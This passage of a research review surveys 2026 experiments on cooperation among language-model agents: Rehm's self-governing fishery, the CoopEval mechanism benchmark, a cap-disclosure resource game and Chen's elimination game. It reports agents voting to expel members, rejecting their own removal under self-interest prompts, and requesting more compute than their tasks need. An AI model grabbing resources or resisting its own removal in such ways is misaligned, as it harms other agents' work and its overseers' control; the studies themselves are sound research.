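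After fishing and talking, the agents legislate:

1. An agent can propose a law as a short Python function. It may set catch limits and fines, move resources between the agents and a common treasury, or remove members from the game.
2. The software runs the law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a constraint, for instance by creating resources from nothing, its author has two chances to repair it.
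3. All the agents see a one-sentence summary and a list of the immediate effects, then vote.
4. A law that wins a majority takes effect and runs again every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

In the runs without laws, the agents can still talk but can't make laws. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each model played five times under each condition, with matching random seeds, so each condition has 40 runs.

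Rehm used two measures of survival, both of which require the fishery to last 12 rounds. The stricter one, "intact-community survival", also requires that no agent starves, while the looser one requires only that at least one agent is left. Deliberate removal doesn't count as a failure under either measure, so a group that expels four of its five members can still count as "intact".

| Condition | Nobody starves | At least one agent left |
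|---|---|---|
| Abundant, no laws | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Abundant, laws | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Tight, no laws | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Tight, laws | 5.0% | 22.5% |
| Fatal, no laws | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Fatal, laws | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Fatal, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Fatal, laws from a dictator | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Fatal, laws and a full treasury | 27.5% | 32.5% |

Comparing the two measures can reveal a group that protects the fish better than it protects its members. In the abundant lake without laws, Mistral Large 3 never overfished, and all five of its fisheries lasted 12 rounds. But some of its agents starved in every run, and on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end.

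### How strong is the evidence for self-government?

The paper's abstract states that self-rule helps when fish are abundant. Of the 40 matched pairs of runs, only the group with laws succeeded in 12, and only the group without laws succeeded in 3. Both groups had the same outcome in the other 25. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the probability to 21 per cent. The result is therefore suggestive at best.

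The test also treats the 40 pairs as independent, although they come from only eight models. Five of the models did better with laws, one did worse and two stayed the same. If laws made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 per cent of the time.

The scores for single models are even less certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 survived none of its five runs without laws and four of five with them, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. A group with an even chance of surviving each run would survive at most one or at least four in three out of eight sets of five runs. Mistral's drop could easily be luck.

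In the tight and fatal lakes, laws made no significant difference. But with only 40 runs per condition and almost no successes, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

### A dictator, a treasury and more time to think

Rehm then tried three changes in the fatal lake. The first changes the agents by giving them extended reasoning before they propose and vote. The second changes the institution by making one agent a dictator, who can pass valid laws without a vote. The third changes the task by giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start. At the lowest capacity, five agents are 7 units short each round, so the treasury could more than cover the shortfall for the whole game, but the agents have to pass a law to distribute it.

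Extended reasoning and the treasury had the same success rate on the stricter measure, but they left groups of very different sizes. All 11 successes with extended reasoning involved removing members, and in the 15 extended-reasoning runs where anyone was left at the end, the average group had 2.2 agents. With the treasury, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

Both improvements are large, with uncorrected p-values of 0.006 for extended reasoning and 0.002 for the treasury. But they may not hold for every model. Only three models succeeded with the treasury, and Qwen 3.5 Flash accounted for five of the 11 successes.

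Six groups succeeded under a dictator, four of them with Qwen 3.5 122B, and the difference from majority rule was not significant. Dictators also passed fewer laws per run than majorities (3.27 compared with 3.73), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the vote.

### Why the laws failed at the ballot

A group in the fatal lake without a reserve can save itself by removing one member early. The agents often proposed this and almost always voted it down. Over the three lakes, they made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531:

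| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Laws with a delayed removal passed more often, perhaps because the list of immediate effects didn't include the removal. But these laws also differed in other ways, and agents proposed them in different situations. Rehm therefore took one law from an earlier run and changed only when the removal happened and what the voters saw. All eight models voted on each version, casting almost 2,400 ballots.

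Only 8.3 per cent of votes favoured the law when the ballot showed that it would remove a named agent at once, compared with 54.7 per cent when the removal would come later. Adding a line that named the future victim reduced support for the delayed removal to 32.6 per cent. In a follow-up, 15 per cent of votes favoured an immediate removal when the ballot showed only the number of victims, so anonymity explains only a small part of the difference. The voters were aware of what the law would do, and mentioned it in their own explanations in two thirds of the ballots with a delayed removal.

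This experiment gives stronger evidence than the survival rates because it has many more observations and holds the law almost constant, but it uses only one law. It may also be reasonable to accept a delayed removal more readily, because the removal depends on a future crisis that may never come.

Agents' willingness to leave depended heavily on the prompt. In a separate set of 5,760 ballots, agents in the fatal lake approved their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest reduced it to 2.5 per cent.

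### Voting on a norm

A study presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026 has agents vote on a shared norm that no software enforces. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) don't tell the agents how their actions lead to payoffs. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, sees some results, and has to infer the rest. The stock regrows according to

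R′ = R + rR(1 − R/K),

where R is what remains after fishing, K is the lake's capacity and r is the growth rate. Unlike in GovSim, where the remaining fish always double until they reach the limit, growth slows as the lake fills up.

Agents can also give up some of their own resources to punish one another. They learn how some of the others fared and can adopt the approach of the more successful ones, which the researchers call social learning. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a norm in ordinary language. The group votes, and all the agents see the winning norm in the next round. Each agent judges whether the others have followed it. A run ends when the stock runs out, the first agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

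The researchers compared seven models in a harsh lake (r = 0.2) and a rich one (r = 0.6), with ten runs per condition. Some groups started with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with selfish or mixed ones. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than every other model. The choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time there, and the starting norms for 2 per cent. Altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes caught too little and starved.

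For three of the models, Gupta and colleagues also removed the vote, the social learning, or both:

| What the agents have | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23.0 |

The last value is a reconstruction. The paper compares the reduced versions with an average of 20.98, and the size of its statistical samples implies that this average covers all four versions. If so, voting alone did better than the full system, and the reported tests compare each version with a pool that includes its own runs, so their probabilities aren't reliable.

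The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting only, GPT-4o groups survived for 16.7 rounds on average, while groups of the other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, survived for 32.3. Groups with selfish starting norms did especially well with voting alone, surviving for 38.2 rounds on average. The researchers suggest that social learning can destabilise such groups, because agents copy whoever has recently caught the most.

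This part of the study is a small benchmark that varies the institution. The models and the lake stay the same, while the agents gain or lose the right to vote and information about how others fared.

### When the agents write the institution

A norm that agents work out among themselves counts as behaviour under the definitions used so far. A law in Rehm's fishery also begins as behaviour, since an agent writes it and others support it. Once it passes, the software enforces it, and an agent can't exceed the new catch limit without incurring the penalty. The same piece of code is both a result of the agents' behaviour and a rule of the game they play next. This is also true of CoopEval's contracts, which models propose and vote on.

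The experimenter sets the procedure for making laws: who may propose one, what it can change, what the ballot shows and how many votes it needs. The agents decide which laws to pass. Comparing runs with and without this procedure is a fair test of it because the agents are the same in both.

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret under the procedure, because each model plays under laws it made. In Han's notation, Y(e, I, m), the institution I now depends on the model m, so changing m also changes I. A model may do well because it fishes with restraint or because it passes good laws that make restraint unnecessary.

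One way to tell these apart is to let one model fish under laws written by another. Here are some invented survival rates:

| | Model A fishes | Model B fishes |
|---|---|---|
| Under A's laws | 80% | 70% |
| Under B's laws | 50% | 20% |

A benchmark in which each model writes its own laws would report only the 80 and the 20. The other two cells show that the laws account for most of the gap, since model B does nearly as well as A under A's laws, and A does much worse under B's laws than under its own.

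Laws written in code make such a swap possible because the same text can run unchanged in another group's game. Rehm did something similar with the ballots, in which all eight models voted on versions of a law that Mistral Small 4 had written. The votes measured whether the models would accept the law, but not how well their fisheries would have done under it.

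## CoopEval: the same language models under different mechanisms

Like Rehm's fishery, CoopEval lets language models write and vote on some of the rules they play under, but it puts different models in the same game. Tewolde and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 as the first comparative study of mechanisms for cooperation. Six models play one another in every combination, both without a mechanism and under repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts, with no retraining between conditions.

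A mechanism qualifies only if it leaves the players free to act as they would in the original game and adds no payoff from outside. This rules out bans and outside subsidies. Tewolde and colleagues also leave out ordinary conversation, because defecting still pays best after a promise that binds nobody. (Discussion did help the groups in GovSim, but they had many rounds in which to react to a broken promise.)

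### Four dilemmas and six models

The benchmark uses four games, each small enough to write down as a table of payoffs:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- The public goods game has three players and the same payoffs as the coin game at the start of this report.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2.
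- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a trustee decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the trustee gets 20 and the investor nothing.

The last two games require more steps of reasoning. A seller who expects the other to name a price of 5 earns 6 by naming 4, but the other seller can work this out and name 3, and so on down to 2. In the trust game, the investor would cooperate with a trustee who shares, and holds back only because the trustee gains by keeping everything.

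The six models tested are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompt tells each model to maximise its own points. It doesn't name the game, and it calls the actions A0 and A1 so that the models can't simply recall advice about "cooperating". Each model gives a probability for each action, and the software picks an action at random using those probabilities. Each combination of models, game and mechanism runs three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

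### Three mechanisms in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Under repetition, the same players meet again after each round with probability δ. Suppose both follow a strategy called grim trigger: they cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects now gets 3, followed by 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

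2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

CoopEval sets δ to 0.8, which makes cooperating worth 10 points and defecting worth 7. In practice, the software always runs 15 rounds and gives each one 0.8 times the weight of the round before, so scores don't depend on chance differences in game length. The models see what happened in the last three rounds.

A contract attaches a charge or reward to each action. The player who chooses an action pays any charge to the other players and receives any reward from them. Each player proposes a contract and votes for as many proposals as they like. The proposal with the most votes wins, but it takes effect only if every player then chooses to sign it.

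Suppose the contract charges a defector t points. A lone defector ends up with 3 − t instead of 3, and its partner with t instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − t, and better against a defector if t > 1, so any charge above 1 makes cooperation dominant. These are a player's payoffs with a charge of 2:

| Player's action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
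|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

A mediator is a program that acts for any player who delegates to it. It chooses the action according to how many players have delegated, and everyone knows its plan in advance. The players propose mediators and vote on them in the same way as for contracts. A good mediator for this game cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does:

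| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. This depends on the mediator cooperating only when both players delegate. A mediator that cooperated when only one player delegated would leave that player with a payoff of 0 against a defector, and one of the paper's sample prompts contains such a mediator.

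### Reputation and the problem of punishment

Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see part of each new partner's past. Tewolde and colleagues test two versions. Reputation− shows the partner's recent games. Reputation+ also shows how the partner's opponents in those games had played beforehand, and how those opponents' own opponents had played.

The longer record helps distinguish players who punish defectors from those who defect against cooperators. Defection carries no penalty unless someone defects against defectors, but a short record makes the punisher look like a defector too. One solution is a rule known as standing. Everyone starts out "good" and becomes "bad" only by defecting against a good player. Good players cooperate with one another and defect against bad players, which does not change their own standing. To apply this rule, players must know whether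 each past victim was good or bad, which requires the information in Reputation+.

### A theorem that permits cooperation without ensuring it

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all four mechanisms. It applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, and another outcome that is better for every player. The players can then obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts, and under repetition or Reputation+ if δ is high enough. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, so no player relies on a threat that it would rather not carry out.

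In each proof, every player does their part in the better outcome as long as the others do, and otherwise returns to the old equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker version for repetition and reputation when players remember only a few rounds, as in the experiments. In this version, the threats need not be credible.

The theorem doesn't exclude bad outcomes. If everybody always defects and refuses every contract, nobody can gain by changing alone, so this too is a subgame perfect equilibrium. A player who delegates to the mediator while the other defects still gets 1. A contract that only one player signs has no effect, and a player who cooperates in a repeated game with a permanent defector loses a point. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether language models would reach the good equilibrium.

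### The scores

To average over the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The table applies the same scale to the results for each game:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
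| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The models without reasoning defected too, although earlier studies had linked defection to reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

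In all four games, repetition, mediation and contracts each beat both forms of reputation, and Reputation− beat Reputation+. The lead of contracts over mediation came nearly all from the public goods game. The two were almost level in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and mediation was slightly ahead in the trust game, where repetition beat both.

Mediation works less well in the public goods game because all three players need to delegate. If only two delegate and the mediator contributes for both, each gets 1 point, the same as if nobody had contributed. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. A random pair drawn from the six models contains neither of them 44 per cent of the time, but a random group of three only 30 per cent. Contracts also need every player to sign, but the models signed more readily than they delegated, and after signing, each player had a simple choice.

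The proposals were also better in the public goods game, where 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the coin in every case. In the trust game, most models managed the equivalent only 50 to 67 per cent of the time, which fits the lower score for contracts there. The vote can select the best proposal, so not every proposal has to be good. In most games, at least one proposal won everybody's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

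### A game in which the order reverses

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt as a check but left it out of the main averages. Two stag hunters get 5 points each in this game. These are the average payoffs:

| Mechanism | Points per player |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67 |
| Contracts | 4.33 |
| Mediation | 4.71 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Reputation+ | 4.89 |
| Reputation− | 4.96 |

The order is almost the reverse of the main ranking. Contracts, which did well in the main averages, were the least effective of the five mechanisms in this game. They helped GPT-4o only a little and Qwen not at all, which earned about 3.5 points with and without them. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. The game itself probably matters too, since a clean record can be enough to reassure players in a stag hunt.

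### Why good records didn't pay

For reputation to work, players with a good record must get better treatment. The models punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so there was little to gain from building a good record. Cooperation also often failed to start. In the opening round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, the models other than Gemini kept their coins or undercut the other seller 50 to 100 per cent of the time.

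Raising δ, the chance of a further round, also had the wrong effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff under Reputation− fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9, although in theory a higher δ should make cooperation easier to sustain. Under Reputation+, the best result also came at 0.7. The models apparently either did not work out the long-run value of a reputation or did so badly.

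Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the reasons the models gave for their decisions. Under reputation, 58 per cent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players, far more than under any other mechanism. In a later account of the project, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily a model can use them to make a good decision. A contract states the new incentives outright, whereas a model has to interpret a history, and a longer history may only add clutter. The poor results of Reputation+ fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. The players also had no way to agree on a shared rule such as standing, which might have made the same records more useful.

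### What happens when the successful models spread

The averages so far assume that each model is equally common. In reality, people would probably switch to models that earn more. Replicator dynamics is a simple way to calculate the effect. Let xᵢ be the share of model i in the population and fᵢ its average payoff against the current mix. At each step, the new share is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ e^(0.1 fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ e^(0.1 fⱼ),

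so models that earn more than average spread and the others shrink. CoopEval starts with equal shares and repeats this for 1,000 steps.

If half the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma without a mechanism always cooperate and half always defect, cooperators initially earn 1 on average and defectors earn 2. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators whatever the mix, so after 100 steps there are about 22,000 defectors for every cooperator. The average payoff falls from 1.5 to almost 1 because almost no cooperators are left to exploit.

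With the mediator that cooperates only if both players delegate, a defector always earns 1. A delegator earns 1 against a defector and 2 against another delegator, so if half the players delegate and half defect, delegators average 1.5. Delegators spread, and their advantage grows as they become more common. The average payoff across all players rises from 1.25 to nearly 2.

CoopEval's results follow the same pattern. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o, the only model that regularly cooperated, disappeared. The average rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition, from 0.70 to almost exactly 1 under mediation, and from 0.80 to almost exactly 1 under contracts. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't do the calculation for reputation because players meet a changing group and the results don't form a table of payoffs for each match-up.

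Part of this improvement comes from removing weak players. For example, the shares of GPT-4o and Qwen shrank, so mediation worked better for the remaining models. The models don't change during the calculation and no new strategy can appear, so the calculation can't show whether cooperation would survive a model trained to exploit the others.

The starting mix can also decide the result. In the repeated game with δ = 0.8, suppose some players follow grim trigger and the rest always defect. Averaged over the rounds with CoopEval's weights, a grim-trigger player earns 2 against another grim-trigger player and 0.8 against a defector, while a defector earns 1.4 against a grim-trigger player and 1 against another defector. Grim trigger spreads only if more than a quarter of the population follows it at the start. Below that, selection leads to the universal defection that the theorem allows. CoopEval's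 calculation starts only from equal shares, which were enough for cooperation to win.

### Which model did best?

The answer depends on the measure, and contracts show this most clearly:

| Model | Average payoff under contracts | Average payoff under mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.14 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.58 |
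| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 |

A score above 1 means a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. This is possible because contracts move points between players. These transfers cancel out over the whole group, so the overall average of 0.80 still measures cooperation, but a single model's score also reflects the points it gave and received.

Claude's low score comes entirely from the public goods game. It earned 0.85 points there, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had kept their coins. On the rescaled measure, it averaged 0.85 over the other three games. Tewolde and colleagues call Claude "overly nice" under some contracts. But the margin of error on its public goods score is 0.62 points, large enough that a single unfavorable contract in one of the three runs could explain the result.

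Tewolde and colleagues also rank the models by deviation ratings, a method for games in which one player's gain isn't always another's loss. The method treats each player as a user choosing a model. It looks for a stable pattern of choices, in which no user would gain by committing in advance to one model, then ranks the models by how little a user would lose by switching to each. Adding a copy of an existing model doesn't change this ranking, but it can change one based on an ordinary average. This matters here because the two versions of Gemini behave alike and make up a third of the population.

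In the public goods game with contracts, Claude had the lowest average payoff of the six models but tied for the best deviation rating. Across all four games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini without reasoning had the best average ranks under contracts, at 2.7 each, and GPT-4o had the worst, at 4.8. Gemini with reasoning ranked first under mediation, at 2.4. The Gemini models did best overall, as Tewolde and colleagues conclude, but the other leading models were often close.

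### How much three runs can show

Three runs are too few to judge any single match-up, as the paper acknowledges. Its conclusions rest on averages over many match-ups, but some of those averages are also less certain than they look. The average for repetition is 0.59, with a margin of error of 0.14 that comes from differences between the four games rather than from the repeated runs. More runs of the same games would therefore hardly reduce the margin, and choosing different games could change the average substantially.

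The scores also depend on the settings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues tested repetition with four other combinations of δ and memory length. All four scored between 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the main setting, so with any of them repetition would have matched contracts and mediation in this game. Reputation's low scores are more robust, since its best alternative setting reached only 0.54.

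For these reasons, Tewolde describes the results as comparing specific implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. The success of contracts and mediation may depend on the voting procedure, which lets every group choose among several designs.

### Contracts that nobody can break

Contracts also have an advantage in CoopEval that the scores don't show, because the software identifies every defector, collects every payment and charges nothing for the service. It sets no upper limit on payments, and one sample contract includes a payment of 18 points for a single action. In a real market, a defector could deny what it did, run out of money or disappear.

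Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the software collects the charge t only with probability q. The expected charge is qt, and players who care about their average payoff will cooperate only if qt is above 1. With a charge of 2, the software has to collect more than half the time. Slightly more than 10 per cent of the time would be enough if the charge were 10, provided defectors could cover it.

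Mediation requires a trusted program that always follows its published plan. Repetition needs an outside party only to tell the players what happened, and reputation needs only an honest record. A platform that already handles its users' payments could reasonably rely on the scores for contracts. For agents that meet without such a platform, the repetition score of 0.59 is more relevant than the contract score of 0.80.

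The games are also much simpler than those reinforcement learning agents play. In Clean Up, a player has to discover that cleaning makes apples grow, and it can clean a little or a lot. In CoopEval, the prompt lists all the payoffs, and cooperating takes one word. A contract that charges for "A1" is easy to write, but one that charges for harvesting too much would have to define "too much" in every state of the orchard. None of the games has an outsider who could be harmed, so the benchmark can't distinguish useful cooperation from collusion. Tewolde lists this distinction among the questions for future work.

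### Newer models

The newest of the six models date from 2025, and the GPT-4o version dates from May 2024. A full rerun of the four mechanisms on newer models doesn't seem to have appeared by early October 2026, but in an August follow-up, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) repeated the baseline without a mechanism. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on the same Prisoner's Dilemma, and all except GPT-4o defected practically every time. Newer models therefore still need a mechanism to cooperate, at least in this game.

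The follow-up adds a fifth mechanism, in which the players learn how similar their decision-making is. Suppose a player believes that the other will copy any change of mind with probability b. If both plan to cooperate and one considers defecting, it expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, which is no better than the 2 it gets from cooperating once b reaches 1/2. This is the same condition as for δ under repetition. The argument is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and many decision theorists hold that a player should consider only what its choice causes.

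Six of the nine models defected at 0 per cent similarity and began to cooperate fully somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and never at 100 per cent. Some models also cooperated when the prompt said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses, so the score could persuade models to cooperate even when it was irrelevant to their choices.

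Kundu and colleagues then computed similarity scores from the models' actual answers on other benchmarks. Depending on the method, these scores recovered between 2 and 80 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. They rank the best methods level with contracts and several others close to mediation, but call the comparison rough. It is rougher than they suggest, because it sets results from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone against CoopEval's averages over four games. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts and mediation both scored above 0.80, so even the best similarity method would rank third.

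### From payoff tables to markets

Two other studies from July 2026 test some of these mechanisms in richer settings. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market with 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can make only one of three goods and benefits only from the other two. A unit costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it, so an agent that makes two units and swaps them for one of each other good gains 6 − 2 = 4. The dilemma arises at delivery, when an agent can take its partner's goods and hand over nothing.

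Ng and Shen compared eight conditions over 200 rounds, including reputation, contracts, mediation, paid punishment and the right to cut off trading partners. Mediation ranked first in a test where a growing number of hostile agents joined the market. Mediation's lead over contracts differs from CoopEval's average, but the two studies measure different things. In every condition, agents in the market meet the same neighbours repeatedly, remember who cheated and can talk freely, so even the baseline includes repetition. The contracts are also agreements between two agents with a fixed penalty of 6, rather than a design that the whole group votes on. Ng and Shen tested only one model, so their results can't show whether the ranking would hold in a mixed population.

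*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) supports CoopEval's finding about contracts, using a game where agents move around a board and bargain over the resources they need. Contracts that the agents negotiated themselves worked better than ordinary trading for a range of models, and those that could be turned into programs worked best. A program leaves less room for dispute about what the agents agreed, but someone still has to run it and collect what they owe.

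## Experiments that change one rule at a time

CoopEval's score for contracts covers all the steps from proposal to payment, so it can't show which step matters most. Other experiments from 2026 keep the agents, their goals and the task the same and try to change a single rule, sometimes by editing only one sentence of the prompt.

### A cap that agents can or can't see

In Resource Commons, the disclosure experiment by Abdullah X, four agents share 100 units of computing power. Each sees how much all four tasks need and how valuable they are, then submits a single request. In the capped versions, the software counts any request above 30 as 30. If the counted requests e₁ to e₄ add up to more than 100, it scales them down in proportion, so agent i receives

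aᵢ = eᵢ × min(1, 100/(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)).

Suppose the four tasks need 10, 20, 30 and 40 units:

| Cap | Requests | Units received | Units the tasks can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 |
| 30 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 30 | 90 |
| 30 | 30, 30, 30, 40 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 80 |
| None | 100, 100, 30, 40 | 37, 37, 11, 15 | 56 |

The cap leaves 10 units idle when requests are honest. It would help with the inflated requests in the last line, because each of the four would count as 30 and the tasks could use 80 units instead of 56.

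Resource Commons isn't a social dilemma in the strict sense, assuming that an agent's payoff depends only on the units its own task can use. If the agents' combined needs fit within the 100 units, an agent gains nothing by asking for more than it needs. If they don't fit, inflated requests can shift units between agents but can't leave all four worse off than honest requests would. The software still hands out all 100 units, so either the tasks use them all, as they would with honest requests, or some agent receives more than it needs and loses nothing.

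X ran 24 versions of the game with four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The prompt told the agents to maximise either their own payoff or everyone's total welfare. In one condition the agents didn't know the number 30, and in another they did. A third condition disclosed the cap and added a short instruction to treat it as a ceiling and request only what the task needs. The table shows how many agents that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30:

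| Goal in the prompt | Hidden cap | Visible cap | Visible cap and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
| Total welfare | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

Disclosure raised these requests by 2.7 percentage points under the selfish goal (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 4.5) and by 5.5 points under the shared one (3.0 to 8.0). Greed doesn't explain this well, since the increase was larger among agents that were supposed to care about everyone. X notes that the pattern fits anchoring, in which answers drift towards a number just mentioned.

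The effect is small, and the measure favors finding it, because an agent that doesn't know the cap has little reason to request exactly 30. An inflated request of 28 wouldn't count in either condition. The 256 decisions are also less varied than they look, because they come from 64 agent positions, each played by four models.

More surprisingly, GPT-4.1 Mini groups without any cap reached an efficiency of 0.997 when each agent pursued its own payoff but only 0.825 when each pursued total welfare. Some agents reasoned that the welfare goal justified requesting enough for the whole system, and when several did so at once, the allocation went wrong, much as in the last line of the first table. With the welfare goal, efficiency rose to 0.958 under the hidden cap and 0.903 under the visible one. X found this pattern only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis to test later.

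The same paper includes a larger experiment on delegation, which compares ways of stating and enforcing a rule against passing restricted files to outsiders.

### Who pays when the group fails

Chen calls the general method institutional red-teaming. Red-teaming normally means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Here the tester changes one rule at a time and looks for harmful group behaviour.

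In Chen's game, three agents hold 12 units between them and have three rounds to pay a required amount into a common fund. Everyone still in the game survives if the fund reaches that amount and is eliminated if it doesn't. Elimination represents an operational loss, such as being shut down. This is a public goods dilemma because each agent would rather keep its units while the others fill the fund.

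The five rules differ in who drops out after an earlier round that leaves the fund short. An agent that drops out takes its remaining units with it. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units, the fund needs 10, and nobody pays anything in the first round:

| Rule | Who drops out | Units left | Can the rest still succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Nobody until the end | 12 | Yes |
| Random | Any of the three | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if the poorest drops out |
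| Vote | Whoever gets the most votes | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if the poorest drops out |
| Poorest | The agent with 1 | 11 | Yes |
| Richest | The agent with 6 | 6 | No |

When the poorest agent bears the loss, the other two can safely wait for it to go and then fill the fund themselves. Generosity is also risky, because an agent that pays a lot in a failed round could become the poorest. When the richest agent bears the loss, it has a strong reason to pay early, but if it doesn't, the group loses the units it needed most.

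These are the percentages of agents eliminated, averaged over all 228 combinations of holdings and targets:

| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
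| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing the rule shifted the share of eliminated agents by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Each of the 35 averages is based on 4 to 6 games in each of the 228 situations, so chance explains little of the larger differences.

Chen correctly concludes that no rule is a safe default, since Gemini 3 Pro did so badly under all or nothing. But that rule was the safest for the other six models and eliminated almost no agents in five of them. It is also inherently more lenient. A group that misses the target in the first round and reaches it in the third loses nobody under all or nothing and up to two agents under the other rules, even if its members behave identically. The differences in the table therefore combine the direct effect of each rule with the agents' response to it. The combined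 effect matters to someone choosing a rule, but it overstates how much the agents' behaviour changed.

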